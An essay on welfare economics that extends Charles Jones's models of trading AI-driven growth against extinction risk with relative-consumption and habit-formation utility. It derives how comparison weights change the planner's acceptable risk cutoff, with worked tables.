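# Relative-consumption and habit-formation utility in models that weigh AI-driven growth against extinction risk

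## The standard calculation: how much extinction risk is growth worth?

Advanced AI could make people far richer, and many researchers think it could also wipe out humanity. A small branch of economics treats the two possibilities as a single gamble and calculates the risk cutoff, which is the highest one-time probability of extinction at which accepting the gamble for faster growth still raises expected welfare. Published cutoffs range from less than 0.001% to nearly 100%. They depend heavily on how much well-being people who already have plenty gain from consuming more.

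The usual assumption is that a person's well-being depends only on their own consumption. Relative-consumption utility instead assumes that people judge what they have against what others have ("keeping up with the Joneses"), and habit-formation utility assumes that they judge it against what they are used to. Under either assumption, a boom that enriches everybody may be worth more or less than the usual calculation gives, which would change the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk.

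The standard calculation comes mainly from Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) weighs AI-driven growth against extinction risk in two small models, both of which require a utility function and a value for human life.

### Utility, its ceiling and the value of a year of life

A utility function u(c) assigns a number to each level of consumption c. Someone choosing between gambles multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and picks the gamble with the highest total. Economists nearly always assume diminishing marginal utility, meaning each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Jones (2025) illustrated this in a set of slides by saying that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television.

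The standard function has constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), so a person feels the same about gambling a tenth of their consumption whether they are rich or poor. A single parameter, γ, fixes how quickly marginal utility falls. When consumption doubles, the next dollar is worth half as much if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2 and an eighth as much if γ is 3. The formula is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) if γ is not 1, and u(c) = ū + log c if γ = 1.

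For γ above 1, the term containing c is negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption grows. Utility therefore rises towards ū but never exceeds it, even with infinite consumption. Log utility has no such ceiling, because it rises by the same amount each time consumption doubles.

In most economic problems the constant ū makes no difference, because adding the same number to every outcome doesn't change their ranking. It matters when one of the outcomes is death, whose utility Jones sets at zero. With γ above 1 and no constant, every life, however comfortable, would have negative utility, and people would prefer to be dead. The constant makes the utility of life positive, and its size determines how much people lose by dying.

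Jones gets that size from what Americans pay to avoid small risks. A typical estimate values a 40-year-old's life at about $10 million. (If a thousand people would each pay $10,000 to escape a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to save one expected life.) Spread over 40 remaining years, that is $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is around $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. In symbols, the value of a year of life is

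v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) · c),

where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. Dividing by it turns utility into consumption, and dividing by c expresses the result in years of one's own consumption.

If today's consumption counts as 1, matching v = 6 makes ū equal to 6 for log utility, 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3. In each case today's average American has a utility of 6. For γ = 2 and γ = 3, ū is also the upper limit on utility, so even unlimited wealth would raise that person's utility by only a sixth with γ = 2 and a twelfth with γ = 3, and most of Jones's results follow from these two fractions.

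### How long to run the AI

In Jones's simpler model, society decides how many years, T, to run a powerful but dangerous AI. Each year raises consumption at rate g and carries a probability δ of extinction. To keep the problem static, Jones lets all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, after which the survivors consume a constant amount forever. The choice belongs to a planner, a hypothetical decision-maker who maximises everyone's welfare. With starting consumption of 1, the planner picks T to make

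e^(−δT) · u(e^(gT))

as large as possible. The left-hand factor is the probability of surviving and the right-hand one is the utility of those who do. Running the AI a little longer costs δ · u(c) in expected lives and brings g · c · u′(c) in extra consumption. The planner stops when the two are equal, which is when

v(c) = g/δ.

Population and the discount rate multiply both sides, so they cancel. As people grow richer, v rises because they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from another dollar. Eventually v reaches g/δ.

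Jones sets g = 10% a year, about five times the American average over the last 150 years, and δ = 1%. The planner keeps using AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. With log utility, v equals 6 + log c, so log c has to reach 4, which means consumption has to grow 55-fold. That takes 40 years and carries a 33% chance of extinction. With γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1 and reaches 10 when c is 11/7. The planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. With γ = 3, consumption rises 27% and the risk is 2%.

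The one-in-three figure for log utility is sensitive to δ, and Jones says his values for δ are made up. When he doubles δ to 2%, the ratio g/δ drops to 5, below the starting value of 6, so the planner never switches the AI on for any value of γ in his table. The cutoff is a yearly risk of 1.67% (10% divided by 6).

The value of 6 is also an average, and v varies a good deal around it. In poor countries consumption is lower, so another dollar matters more and v is smaller. By the same reasoning, poorer people would accept more extinction risk than rich people.

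### A one-time gamble on permanently faster growth

In Jones's richer model, the extinction risk comes once rather than every year. Society makes a single decision about whether to adopt the AI. If it does, it faces an immediate risk of extinction and, if it survives, enjoys faster growth forever. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year. With AI, it grows at 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, which is Jones's version of a technological singularity.

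Welfare is now a sum over all future years, with later years counting for less. The effective discount rate, d, is 2% in his baseline: 1% for impatience net of births and 1% for ordinary mortality. For γ above 1, welfare per person alive at the start comes to

U = ū/d − 1/(γ−1) × 1/(d + (γ−1)g).

The first term is the welfare people would have if they lived at the ceiling from the first day. The second is the shortfall, which is smaller when consumption grows faster. The risk cutoff is 1 minus the ratio of welfare without AI to welfare with it.

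For γ = 2, living at the ceiling would be worth 7/0.02 = 350. Growth of 2% leaves a shortfall of 1/0.04 = 25, for a total of 325, and growth of 10% leaves a shortfall of 1/0.12 = 8.3, for a total of 341.7. The cutoff is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Infinite consumption removes the shortfall and raises the cutoff to 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%. Moving from 2% to 10% growth thus provides two-thirds of the gain that infinite consumption would.

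| γ | Risk cutoff for 10% growth | Risk cutoff for infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

The cutoff for infinite consumption also has a formula of its own, in which the separate influences are easier to see:

1/(1 + (γ−1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ−1)g₀/d),

where v is today's value and g₀ is growth without AI. With γ = 2 the left-hand fraction is 1/7, the room still left below the ceiling. The right-hand one is 1/2, because ordinary growth would in time fill half of that room anyway. Greater patience lowers d and with it the cutoff, since patient people put more weight on a long future in which ordinary growth would have made them rich regardless. For γ at or below 1 there is no ceiling, and Jones's planner would accept any risk short of certain death in exchange for infinite consumption. He finds this unappealing and takes it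 as a reason to prefer γ above 1.

If AI also halved ordinary mortality, the 4.9% cutoff would rise to 29%, because extra years of life, unlike extra consumption, do not have diminishing returns.

The inputs are rough. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) still values a life at $10 million but uses a newer figure for consumption, $56,000 per person. By the same division, a year of life is then worth about 4.5 years of consumption instead of 6. Using 4.5 in the formula for U raises the γ = 2 cutoff for 10% growth from 4.9% to 6.3%. (This arithmetic is not Jones's. ū becomes 5.5, the two totals become 250 and 266.7, and 1 − 250/266.7 is 6.3%.) The change is modest compared with the sevenfold drop in the cutoff between log utility and γ = 2.

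Jones himself raises a deeper objection, which is that his planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each individual faces the same odds. Many people think the risk of extinction is much worse, and if they are right, all of these cutoffs are too high.

### Higher and lower estimates

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask the same question about an AI that takes over the running of the economy. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI leads to human extinction or something close to it.) Without the takeover, the economy grows 1.75% a year. The takeover makes growth much faster unless the AI's goals turn out to conflict with human flourishing, in which case everyone dies immediately. In their main case, growth reaches 30% and the discount rate is 3%.

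They find a sharp break at γ = 1. With γ = 0.7 the planner accepts any risk short of certainty, because discounted welfare with the AI is infinite. Log utility gives a cutoff of 45%. At γ = 1.5, which they consider realistic, the cutoff is 0.28%, and at γ = 2 it is about 0.001%. (One sentence of the paper has 0.0028% for γ = 1.5, but its table and its closing discussion both have 0.28%.)

The drop is in the same direction as in Jones but differs in size, and the difference seems to come more from the value of life than from γ. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at subsistence consumption and measure consumption in multiples of subsistence, rather than matching their utility function to what people pay for safety. A starting level of about 47,000 times subsistence reproduces their cutoffs for γ = 1, 1.5 and 2. This is roughly the level one gets by entering yearly consumption in dollars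 and setting subsistence at one dollar. With γ = 2, their utility function is 1 − 1/C, where C is consumption in multiples of subsistence, so a year of life is worth C − 1 years of consumption, or about 47,000 at that starting level. Jones's figure, based on observed behaviour, is 6.

Setting v = 6 in their scenario gives the right-hand column below. For γ = 2, yearly utility is 7 − 1/c. Welfare without AI is 7/0.03 − 1/(0.03 + 0.0175) = 212.3, and with AI it is 7/0.03 − 1/(0.03 + 0.30) = 230.3. The cutoff is 1 − 212.3/230.3 = 7.8%. The same steps give the column's other values. The middle and right-hand columns are calculated from the published formulas and do not appear in either paper.

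| γ | Cutoff in Growiec and Prettner | Value of a year of life it implies, in years of consumption | Cutoff with v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | about 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | about 47,000 | 7.8% |

The break at γ = 1 remains in a weaker form, with curvature still reducing the tolerable risk several-fold. But the finding that a planner with realistic risk aversion would tolerate almost no risk depends on a value of life that people's observed choices do not support. Any test of a new utility function has to hold v at its observed level, or it will confuse the effect of the new function with an unintended change in the value of life.

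Other recent work changes the gamble but keeps the utility function. Jones (2025) assumes that AI will arrive regardless and calculates how much to spend on making it safer. If γ = 2, the extinction risk over the next decade is 1%, and spending could remove half of that risk, the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, even with no weight on future generations.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that the literature mostly assumes halting development carries no risk. If dangerous technology already exists, faster development can lower the total risk, because protective inventions arrive sooner and societies become rich enough to pay for safety. The growth rate that minimises risk is then typically above zero, and below that rate there is no trade-off between growth and safety. The probability compared with the cutoff should therefore be the extra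 risk from going faster, minus the risk from dangers that going slower would prolong. This argument does not change the value of consumption. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, find that extinction risk makes people more impatient and so less inclined to invest in avoiding it. In a draft, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, Currie (2026) finds that competing AI developers eventually stop racing once they are rich enough, provided the race raises consumption.

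### Absolute consumption and reference consumption

In Jones's models and the p(doom) paper, utility depends only on absolute consumption. Growiec and Prettner mention a few predecessors, all of which also used CRRA, and describe the area as unexplored. They propose an extension that would separate risk aversion from the willingness to shift consumption over time, which CRRA ties together. Utility would still not depend on other people's consumption or on a person's own past consumption.

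In relative-consumption and habit models, utility depends on a person's own consumption and on reference consumption, the level against which they judge it. Under an external habit, other people's present or past consumption sets the reference, and the individual takes it as given. A neighbour's new car, for example, raises the reference. Under an internal habit, the reference comes from the person's own past consumption, so a foresighted person considers that a luxury enjoyed this year will feel ordinary the next. Utility may depend on the ratio of own consumption to the reference or on the difference between them.

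The planner therefore also has to count the effect of each person's consumption on everyone else's reference level. A worker whose consumption rises by 57% while other people's stays the same moves well ahead of them. If AI raises everyone's consumption by 57%, the worker can buy just as much but moves ahead of nobody. In Jones's model, the worker's utility is the same in both cases.

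## Choosing between a ratio and a difference

In 1949 the Harvard economist James Duesenberry used the problem of the worker whose raise leaves him level with his neighbours to explain a puzzle about saving. *James Duesenberry as a practitioner of behavioral economics* (McCormick, 2018) recounts the puzzle. Three sets of American data seemed to conflict. Between 1869 and 1929 incomes grew, but the fraction of income that the country saved did not. Household surveys from 1935–36 and 1941–42 showed rich families saving a larger fraction than poor ones. In the yearly national figures from 1929 on, the fraction also rose with income, though at a different rate.

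Duesenberry argued that people spend to keep up with the goods they see around them. A poor family constantly meets people with better things and spends nearly all it has to narrow the gap, while a rich family seldom meets such people and finds saving easier. If every income doubles, the poor family is still poor next to its neighbours and still saves little, which is why the national saving rate does not change. Duesenberry explained the yearly swings in that rate by the family's own past, since a household that loses income in a recession saves less to protect the way of life it is used to. His theory therefore already included both kinds of reference consumption, other people's and one's own in the past.

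The saving data do not prove that people compare themselves with others, because Friedman (1957), in *The Relation Between the Permanent Income and Relative Income Hypotheses*, explained the same pattern without assuming that they do. In any one year, many of the high earners in a survey are having an unusually good year. They base their spending on their normal income, which is lower, so they appear to save a lot. McCormick nevertheless thinks Duesenberry's theory is better and regrets that it has almost vanished from economics.

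Duesenberry's idea can also be written with more than one formula. Friedman describes researchers who measured a family's position by its percentile in the income distribution or, where they lacked the data, by the ratio of its income to the group's average. *The Relative Income Hypothesis*, a later paper, models the same idea by assuming that people care about the difference between their own consumption and their reference group's.

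Forty years after Duesenberry, finance economists used comparison for a different purpose, to explain asset returns. Over almost a century, American stocks had returned about six percentage points a year more than safe bills, and the standard utility function could not explain such a large premium with ordinary levels of risk aversion. Abel (1990), in *Asset Prices Under Habit Formation and Catching Up with the Joneses*, proposed a utility function in which people judge their consumption against last period's average or against their own past. For some parameter values, it produced a premium as large as the historical one. Gali (1994), in *Keeping Up with the Joneses*, asked how caring about other people's consumption affects the share of wealth that people put into risky assets and the premium those assets earn. Duesenberry, Abel and Gali were not trying to work out what growth is worth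 to a society.

### Keeping up and catching up

In Gali's paper, people compare their consumption with what others consume now, which economists call keeping up with the Joneses. In Abel's 1990 paper, they compare it with what others consumed in the past, which is called catching up. Suppose everyone's consumption jumps by 57%, as in the example of the worker. Under keeping up, the reference jumps at the same time, so nobody gets ahead of it. Under catching up with a one-year lag, everyone is well ahead of the reference for a year, until it rises by the same 57%.

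Either way, the reference is an external habit, because no individual's spending noticeably changes the average. Keeping up is simpler to analyse, since identical people who grow richer together always consume exactly the reference amount.

### The two formulas

Let c be a person's own consumption, C the reference and a the comparison weight. With CRRA curvature, the ratio form is

u = (c / C^a)^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

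and the difference form is

u = (c − aC)^(1−γ) / (1−γ).

The ratio and difference forms both become logarithms when γ is 1 and reduce to the standard function when a is 0. Adding the constant ū to either form doesn't change the value of an extra dollar.

The ratio form uses c / C^a, which equals c^(1−a) × (c/C)^a, a weighted blend of a person's consumption and their consumption relative to others'. The difference form, c − aC, subtracts the same amount however much the person consumes. If a = 0.5 and everyone else consumes $40,000, the first $20,000 of a person's consumption goes to meeting the standard that others set, and utility depends on the rest.

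Take a = 0.5 and start everyone at a consumption of 1, so that the quantity inside the brackets starts at 1 in the ratio form and 0.5 in the difference form. If only the worker's consumption rises by 57%, that quantity rises to 1.57 in the ratio form (up 57%) and to 1.07 in the difference form (up 114%). If everyone's consumption rises by 57%, it rises to 1.57/√1.57 = 1.25 in the ratio form (up 25%) and to 1.57 − 0.785 = 0.785 in the difference form (up 57%). In both forms the worker gains less from the general boom than from the private raise, but the percentage increases are larger in the difference form.

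### Why growth for everyone is worth a fraction 1 − a

The private value of an extra unit of consumption is the utility one person gains from it while the reference stays fixed. Differentiating with respect to c gives

ratio: c^(−γ) × C^(−a(1−γ))

difference: (c − aC)^(−γ).

A planner who gives the extra unit to everyone also has to count the rise in C. Differentiating with respect to C gives a loss of a × (c/C) times the private value in the ratio form and a times the private value in the difference form. When everyone consumes the same amount, c/C is 1, so the loss is a times the private value in both. What remains is

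planner's value = (1 − a) × private value.

When a = 0.5, giving everyone an extra dollar raises each person's utility half as much as giving one to that person alone.

The two forms agree here because of how the comparison weight is defined. *Discounting and Relative Consumption* (Johansson-Stenman and Sterner, 2013) calls it the "degree of positionality" and defines it as the fraction of the utility from the last dollar that comes from increased relative consumption. When everybody gets the dollar, nobody's relative consumption increases, so that fraction of the utility disappears. Any utility function with a comparison weight of a at the point in question therefore gives the same factor.

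Ljungqvist and Uhlig, in *Tax Policy and Aggregate Demand Management Under Catching Up with the Joneses*, derive the factor in another way. People in their model work too much because each ignores the effect of their own spending on everyone else's reference. In the difference form, if the reference is a times current average consumption, the tax on labour income that corrects this is exactly a, since a fraction a of any general rise in consumption adds nothing to anyone's utility. If the reference is instead a times the previous period's average consumption, the long-run tax is slightly lower, at a times the discount factor, because the harm comes one period later.

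At a = 1 the ratio form becomes (c/C)^(1−γ)/(1−γ), which depends only on relative consumption and doesn't change if c and C double together. Growth that reaches everyone equally then has no value, so no extinction risk would be worth taking for it. Abel (2006), in *Equity Premia with Benchmark Levels of Consumption*, points out that people with such preferences are indifferent to the scale of the economy. He had ruled the case out in earlier work on an economy with investment, because a benevolent planner there would have no reason to prefer a large economy to a small one.

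If growth were worthless, it would not show in asset prices. Abel, following Gali, shows that asset prices in the pure-ratio economy with keeping up are the same as in an ordinary economy with logarithmic utility and no comparison. In that ordinary economy, growth adds to well-being without limit. Asset prices depend on how fast the value of an extra dollar changes from one period to the next, so a constant factor such as 1 − a cancels out. A utility function that fits the stock market well may therefore still be badly wrong about the value of growth.

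Estimates of a have to come from elsewhere, and they vary widely. Johansson-Stenman and Sterner report that survey experiments put the average near 0.5. Wendner and Goulder argued for 0.2 to 0.4 in a review, and some studies of reported happiness suggest a figure close to 1. Across this range, the planner's value of an extra dollar could be from 80% of the private value to almost nothing.

### How quickly the value of growth falls

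The factor 1 − a applies at a given level of consumption. Weighing a large boom also requires social curvature, s, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as everyone gets richer together. The standard calculation assumes s equals individual risk aversion, R, but the two differ when utility depends on comparison.

In the ratio form, holding C fixed, the private value of an extra unit is proportional to c^(−γ), so R equals γ. If everyone's consumption rises together, C equals c and the private value becomes

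c^(−γ) × c^(−a(1−γ)) = c^(−[a + (1−a)γ]).

The planner's value is 1 − a times this and falls at the same rate. Hence

s = a + (1 − a)R.

In the difference form, setting C equal to c turns the private value into ((1 − a)c)^(−γ), so s equals γ. Individual risk aversion is larger than γ. When c and C are equal, only a share 1 − a of consumption lies above the standard that others set, and a 1% change in one person's consumption changes that share by 1/(1 − a)%. With a = 0.5, a 1% loss is a 2% loss of the part that counts. So R is γ/(1 − a), and

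s = (1 − a)R.

Ljungqvist and Uhlig give the same pair of values for the individual and the planner.

The parameter γ thus means different things in the two formulas, and a comparison between them has to hold R fixed, because R can be inferred from individual choices. Inserting a difference with a = 0.5 into the standard model while leaving γ at 2 raises individual risk aversion, R, from 2 to 4. Keeping R at 2 requires lowering γ to 1.

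Both results are cases of a single formula. Johansson-Stenman and Sterner, who were working on the discount rate for climate policy, use a family of utility functions similar to one that Dupor and Liu published in 2003. In the notation used here it is

u = x^(1−s) / (1−s), where x = [(c^(1−ω) − a·C^(1−ω)) / (1 − a)]^(1/(1−ω)).

When everyone consumes the same amount, x is simply c, so s is the social curvature. Individual risk aversion works out at (s − aω)/(1 − a), which rearranges to

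s = (1 − a)R + aω.

Setting ω to 0 gives the difference form. As ω tends to 1, the function approaches the ratio form, and values in between give intermediate cases.

In this family, the payment that exactly makes up for everyone else getting a dollar richer is a × (c/C)^ω, so ω determines how that payment changes with a person's relative consumption. With a = 0.5, somebody who consumes the average amount needs 50 cents in either form. Somebody who consumes twice the average still needs 50 cents in the difference form but a dollar in the ratio form. Researchers could in principle ask people about such trades. Johansson-Stenman and Sterner knew of no quantitative estimates of ω, beyond what follows from assuming that people want to consume more when others do.

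For R = 2, the formulas give these values:

| Comparison weight a | Planner's value as a share of private value | s, ratio form | s, difference form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

The choice of form matters most near a curvature of 1, because utility has no upper bound when curvature is below 1. In the ratio form, social curvature is s = 1 + (1 − a)(R − 1), so when R is above 1 and a is below 1, comparison lowers s towards 1 but s never reaches it. In the difference form, social curvature is 1 or less whenever a is at least 1 − 1/R. For R = 2, that threshold is 0.5, which matches the survey experiments' estimate of a.

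R is uncertain. Johansson-Stenman and Sterner collect estimates that include values near 1 from studies of household consumption, 2.5 to 3 for people who own stocks, and a mean above 3 but a median of 0.9 in a large sample.

### Worth less now, but falling more slowly

For R above 1, the planner values an extra dollar less than individuals do under both forms. But as everyone gets richer, that value falls more slowly than individual risk aversion would suggest. One might expect the opposite, that people who compare themselves with others would get less and less out of a general boom.

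The reason is that other people's consumption both makes a person worse off and changes how much they want another dollar. According to Abel, Dupor and Liu call the loss of utility "jealousy" and the stronger desire for another dollar "keeping up with the Joneses". This section uses both terms without reference to timing. Jealousy produces the factor 1 − a, while the stronger desire slows the decline in the value of another dollar. A person who gets 1% richer alone values the next dollar R% less. If the neighbours also get 1% richer, the person loses ground, and the next dollar regains a(R − ω)% of its value. With a = 0.5 and R = 2, the value of the next dollar falls by 2 − 0.5 = 1.5% in the ratio form and 2 − 1 = 1% in the difference form.

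In the ratio form, this holds only if R is above 1. With R = 0.5 and a = 0.5, s would be 0.75, and the value of growth would fall faster than individual choices suggest.

The two effects work in opposite directions, and for a large enough boom the slower decline outweighs the other effect. The next table shows the planner's value of an extra dollar as everyone's consumption grows, again with a = 0.5 and R = 2, and with the private value of an extra dollar today set to 1. The entries are x^(−2) without comparison, 0.5 × x^(−1.5) for the ratio and 0.5 × x^(−1) for the difference, where x is consumption as a multiple of today's.

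| Everyone's consumption | No comparison | Ratio form | Difference form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (today) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| 16 | 0.0039 | 0.0078 | 0.031 |

Each extra dollar is worth less than in the standard calculation until consumption has doubled in the difference form, or quadrupled in the ratio form, and more after that. At sixteen times today's consumption, the next dollar is worth twice the standard figure in the ratio form and eight times in the difference form. A calculation that multiplies the benefits of growth by 1 − a and changes nothing else will therefore understate the value of a very large boom.

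### What speaks for each form

The ratio form is easier to work with. Individual risk aversion stays at γ however far a person's consumption is from the reference, and utility is defined at any positive level of consumption. Abel chose the ratio form because it allows exact formulas for asset prices. He notes that the difference form needs extra restrictions to keep consumption from falling below the reference.

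In the difference form with a = 0.5, a person who consumes half the average has nothing left after meeting the standard that others set, so another dollar is infinitely valuable to them. The formula breaks down for anyone poorer. Keeping-up models with identical people avoid this problem because everyone consumes the average. It would be serious in a model of an actual country, where many people live on less than half the average.

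The argument for the difference form is that people may be more frightened of losses when they have little to spare. With the reference fixed, individual risk aversion is γ × c/(c − aC). If γ = 1 and a = 0.5, it is 1.33 for someone who consumes twice the reference amount, 2 for someone at the reference, 3 for someone at three-quarters of it and 6 for someone at 60% of it. The ratio form gives 2 in all four cases. John Campbell and John Cochrane, two finance economists whose habit model uses a difference, had made the same point in favour of their approach.

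Duesenberry's recession families fit this pattern to some extent. They would rather run down their savings than live below the level they are used to, and McCormick sees them as an early case of loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. But the extra caution appears only if the reference stays where it was. Under keeping up, a recession that hits everyone equally lowers the reference in the same proportion, so risk aversion stays at 2. Under catching up, where the reference is half of last year's average, a fall of a quarter in everyone's consumption would raise risk aversion to 3 for a year. The strongest argument for the difference form therefore applies to references that move slowly.

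### If comparison grows with wealth

Another objection to both the ratio and the difference is that they keep the comparison weight constant as a society grows rich, as does every other member of Dupor and Liu's family of utility functions. Turri (2026), in *Human, All Too Human Growth*, raises this objection to the ratio form, the usual choice in macroeconomics. In that form, the constant weight also makes individuals and a planner choose the same growth rate.

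Turri draws on two older ideas. Thorstein Veblen and Abraham Maslow treated status as a kind of luxury, which people care about once they have met more basic needs. Fred Hirsch and Robert Frank argued that status is scarce because an economy can produce more cars for everyone but can't raise everyone's rank at once. Status therefore remains scarce even as goods become plentiful.

Johansson-Stenman and Sterner think the evidence suggests that comparison matters more as people get richer, but they call it inconclusive and cite work by Moav and Neeman in which the poor can be especially concerned with status.

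To capture the scarcity argument, Turri replaces the blend inside the ratio form with one in which absolute and relative consumption are complements, so that more of one is of little use without more of the other. If c is measured in multiples of today's consumption and a₀ is today's comparison weight, the blend is

x = [(1 − a₀) × c^(−k) + a₀ × (c/C)^(−k)]^(−1/k),

with CRRA utility applied to x. The number k is above zero and measures how strongly the two depend on each other. (Turri writes the formula with an elasticity of substitution η, and k is (1 − η)/η.) As k approaches zero, the ratio form returns.

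When everyone grows richer together, c rises without limit while c/C stays at 1. The effect of absolute consumption on the blend then levels off. With a₀ = 0.5 and k = 1, the blend is 2c/(1 + c), which equals 1 today and 1.82 when consumption is ten times higher, and never reaches 2. Utility therefore has a ceiling for any γ. The ratio form has a ceiling only when R is above 1, and the difference form may have none even then.

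The planner's share of the private value is no longer constant. It is

(1 − a₀) / (1 − a₀ + a₀ × c^k),

which for the same numbers comes to 1/(1 + c). Today it is a half. It drops to a third when consumption has doubled and to one-eleventh when it has grown tenfold, and it tends to zero as growth continues. Individuals in that rich society would still want another dollar badly, almost entirely to get ahead of one another, and a dollar for everyone would do them hardly any good.

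Turri's form also changes the result about slower decline. A formula in the paper's appendix rearranges to

s = (1 − a)R + a(1 + k),

where a is now the comparison weight at the current level of consumption and rises towards 1. This has the same shape as the formula for Dupor and Liu's family, with 1 + k in place of ω. For R = 2 and k = 1, s is 2 at every level of consumption. If today's comparison weight is 0.5, an extra dollar for everyone is then worth exactly half the standard figure today, after a doubling and after a sixteenfold rise, and the large boom never becomes more valuable than in the standard calculation. With k below 1 it eventually does. With k above 1, the value of growth falls even faster than individual risk aversion suggests. Turri treats the elasticity behind k as a free parameter and does not estimate it.

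## Accepting risk for a little more growth

To add relative consumption to Jones's simpler model, we need only assume that people judge their consumption against everyone else's, and that this reference level rises as fast as their own consumption. The planner still chooses how many years, T, to run an AI with growth rate g and yearly extinction risk δ.

The value of a year of life stays at 6 years of consumption, the rate at which individuals pay for their own safety when other people's spending doesn't change. The results below for a comparison weight above zero come from putting the ratio and difference forms into Jones's published model, and are not his own results.

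### The new stopping rule

Let C be everyone's consumption as a multiple of today's, and U(C) the utility each person has when everyone consumes C. As before, the planner weighs the expected loss of life, δ · U(C), against the extra consumption, g · C. Because everyone receives that consumption, it is worth only 1 − a times its private value. The planner stops when

δ · U(C) = (1 − a) · g · C · (private value of an extra unit).

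Since the value of a year of life, v(C), is measured with the private value of an extra unit, the rule becomes

v(C) = (1 − a) g/δ.

Dividing both sides by 1 − a gives Jones's rule with a higher value of life. If a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption to someone paying alone, it is worth 8.6 years when everyone pays and a is 0.3, or 12 years when a is 0.5. The value is higher because giving up a dollar hurts people less when everyone else gives one up too, not because they love life more.

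The same reasoning gives the risk cutoff for a small, one-time gain. Suppose AI would permanently raise everyone's consumption by 1%. Measured in years of consumption, extinction costs 6 for each year of life lost, and the gain is worth 0.01 × (1 − a) for each year lived. The highest acceptable probability of extinction is therefore

(1 − a)/600.

Without comparison, the acceptable risk is 1 in 600. It falls to 1 in 857 if a is 0.3 and 1 in 1,200 if a is 0.5. The ratio and difference forms give the same results, and individual risk aversion, R, doesn't affect them, because a 1% gain barely changes the value of the next dollar.

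### When the planner never starts

At today's consumption v is 6, so the first moment of running the AI is worth its risk only if 6 is less than (1 − a)g/δ. Equivalently, the comparison weight has to satisfy

a < 1 − 6δ/g.

For Jones's values of g = 10% and δ = 1%, the threshold is 0.4. If a is at least 0.4 and social curvature, s, is at least 1, the planner never starts, because v only rises as people get richer, which makes the AI less attractive each year. The survey average of about 0.5 is above the threshold, while the range Wendner and Goulder proposed, 0.2 to 0.4, reaches it only at the upper end.

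This threshold depends on numbers that nobody knows well. Halving δ to 0.5% raises the threshold to 0.7, and raising δ to 1.5% lowers it to 0.1. Jones's more recent consumption figure, which makes a year of life worth 4.5 years of consumption, raises it to 0.55.

Some current proposals would allow much larger risks than Jones's 1% a year. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, discusses a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk that each frontier AI company may create, for example at 1% a month. Without comparison, a company operating at that cap would have to raise everyone's consumption by more than 6% a month to justify the risk, which would double consumption every year. With a = 0.3, the required increase is 8.6% a month, which would nearly triple consumption every year.

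Faster growth helps only if the risk doesn't rise with it. Gan distinguishes the danger of operating a model, which accumulates month by month, from the danger of moving to a stronger one, which depends on how far capabilities advance. If nearly all the danger comes from moving to stronger models, and consumption follows capabilities, then doubling the speed of progress doubles both g and δ. The ratio g/δ stays the same, so a planner who would not start a slow AI would not start a fast one either.

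### How long the planner runs the AI

If the AI is worth starting, the stopping point also depends on social curvature. It is convenient to measure utility so that an extra unit of consumption for one person is worth 1 today. Then U(1) is 6, and as everyone grows richer,

U(C) = 6 + (1 − a) × (C^(1−s) − 1)/(1 − s),

or 6 + (1 − a) log C if s is 1. The private value of an extra unit is C^(−s), so v(C) is C^(s−1) × U(C).

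With a = 0.3, s = 1 and Jones's ratio g/δ of 10, v has to rise from 6 to 7. Since v is 6 + 0.7 log C, log C has to reach 1.43, which means consumption has to grow 4.2-fold. At 10% growth this takes about 14 years and carries a 13% risk of extinction, compared with 40 years and 33% in Jones's calculation with log utility.

With R = 2, the two forms give different answers:

- In the ratio form, s is 0.3 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.7 and v(C) is 7C^0.7 − 1. It reaches 7 when C^0.7 is 8/7. Consumption is then 21% higher, after 1.9 years and at a risk of 1.9%.
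- In the difference form, s is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 and v(C) is 7.75C^0.4 − 1.75. It reaches 7 when C^0.4 is 8.75/7.75. Consumption is then 35% higher, after three years and at a risk of 3.0%.

The accepted risk was 4.4% when utility included no comparison. The difference form allows more risk than the ratio form because, under the difference form, the value of an extra dollar falls more slowly as everyone gets richer.

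The table gives the total extinction risk the planner accepts for other comparison weights.

| Comparison weight a | s = 1 | R = 2, ratio form | R = 2, difference form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 0.1 | 28% | 3.9% | 4.3% |
| 0.2 | 22% | 3.1% | 3.9% |
| 0.3 | 13% | 1.9% | 3.0% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If comparison grows with wealth, as Turri suggests, the planner accepts even less risk. With R = 2, a comparison weight of 0.3 today and Turri's k equal to 1, each extra dollar for everyone is worth 0.7 times the standard figure at every level of consumption, and the planner accepts a risk of 1.4%.

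### Forgetting that everyone gets richer

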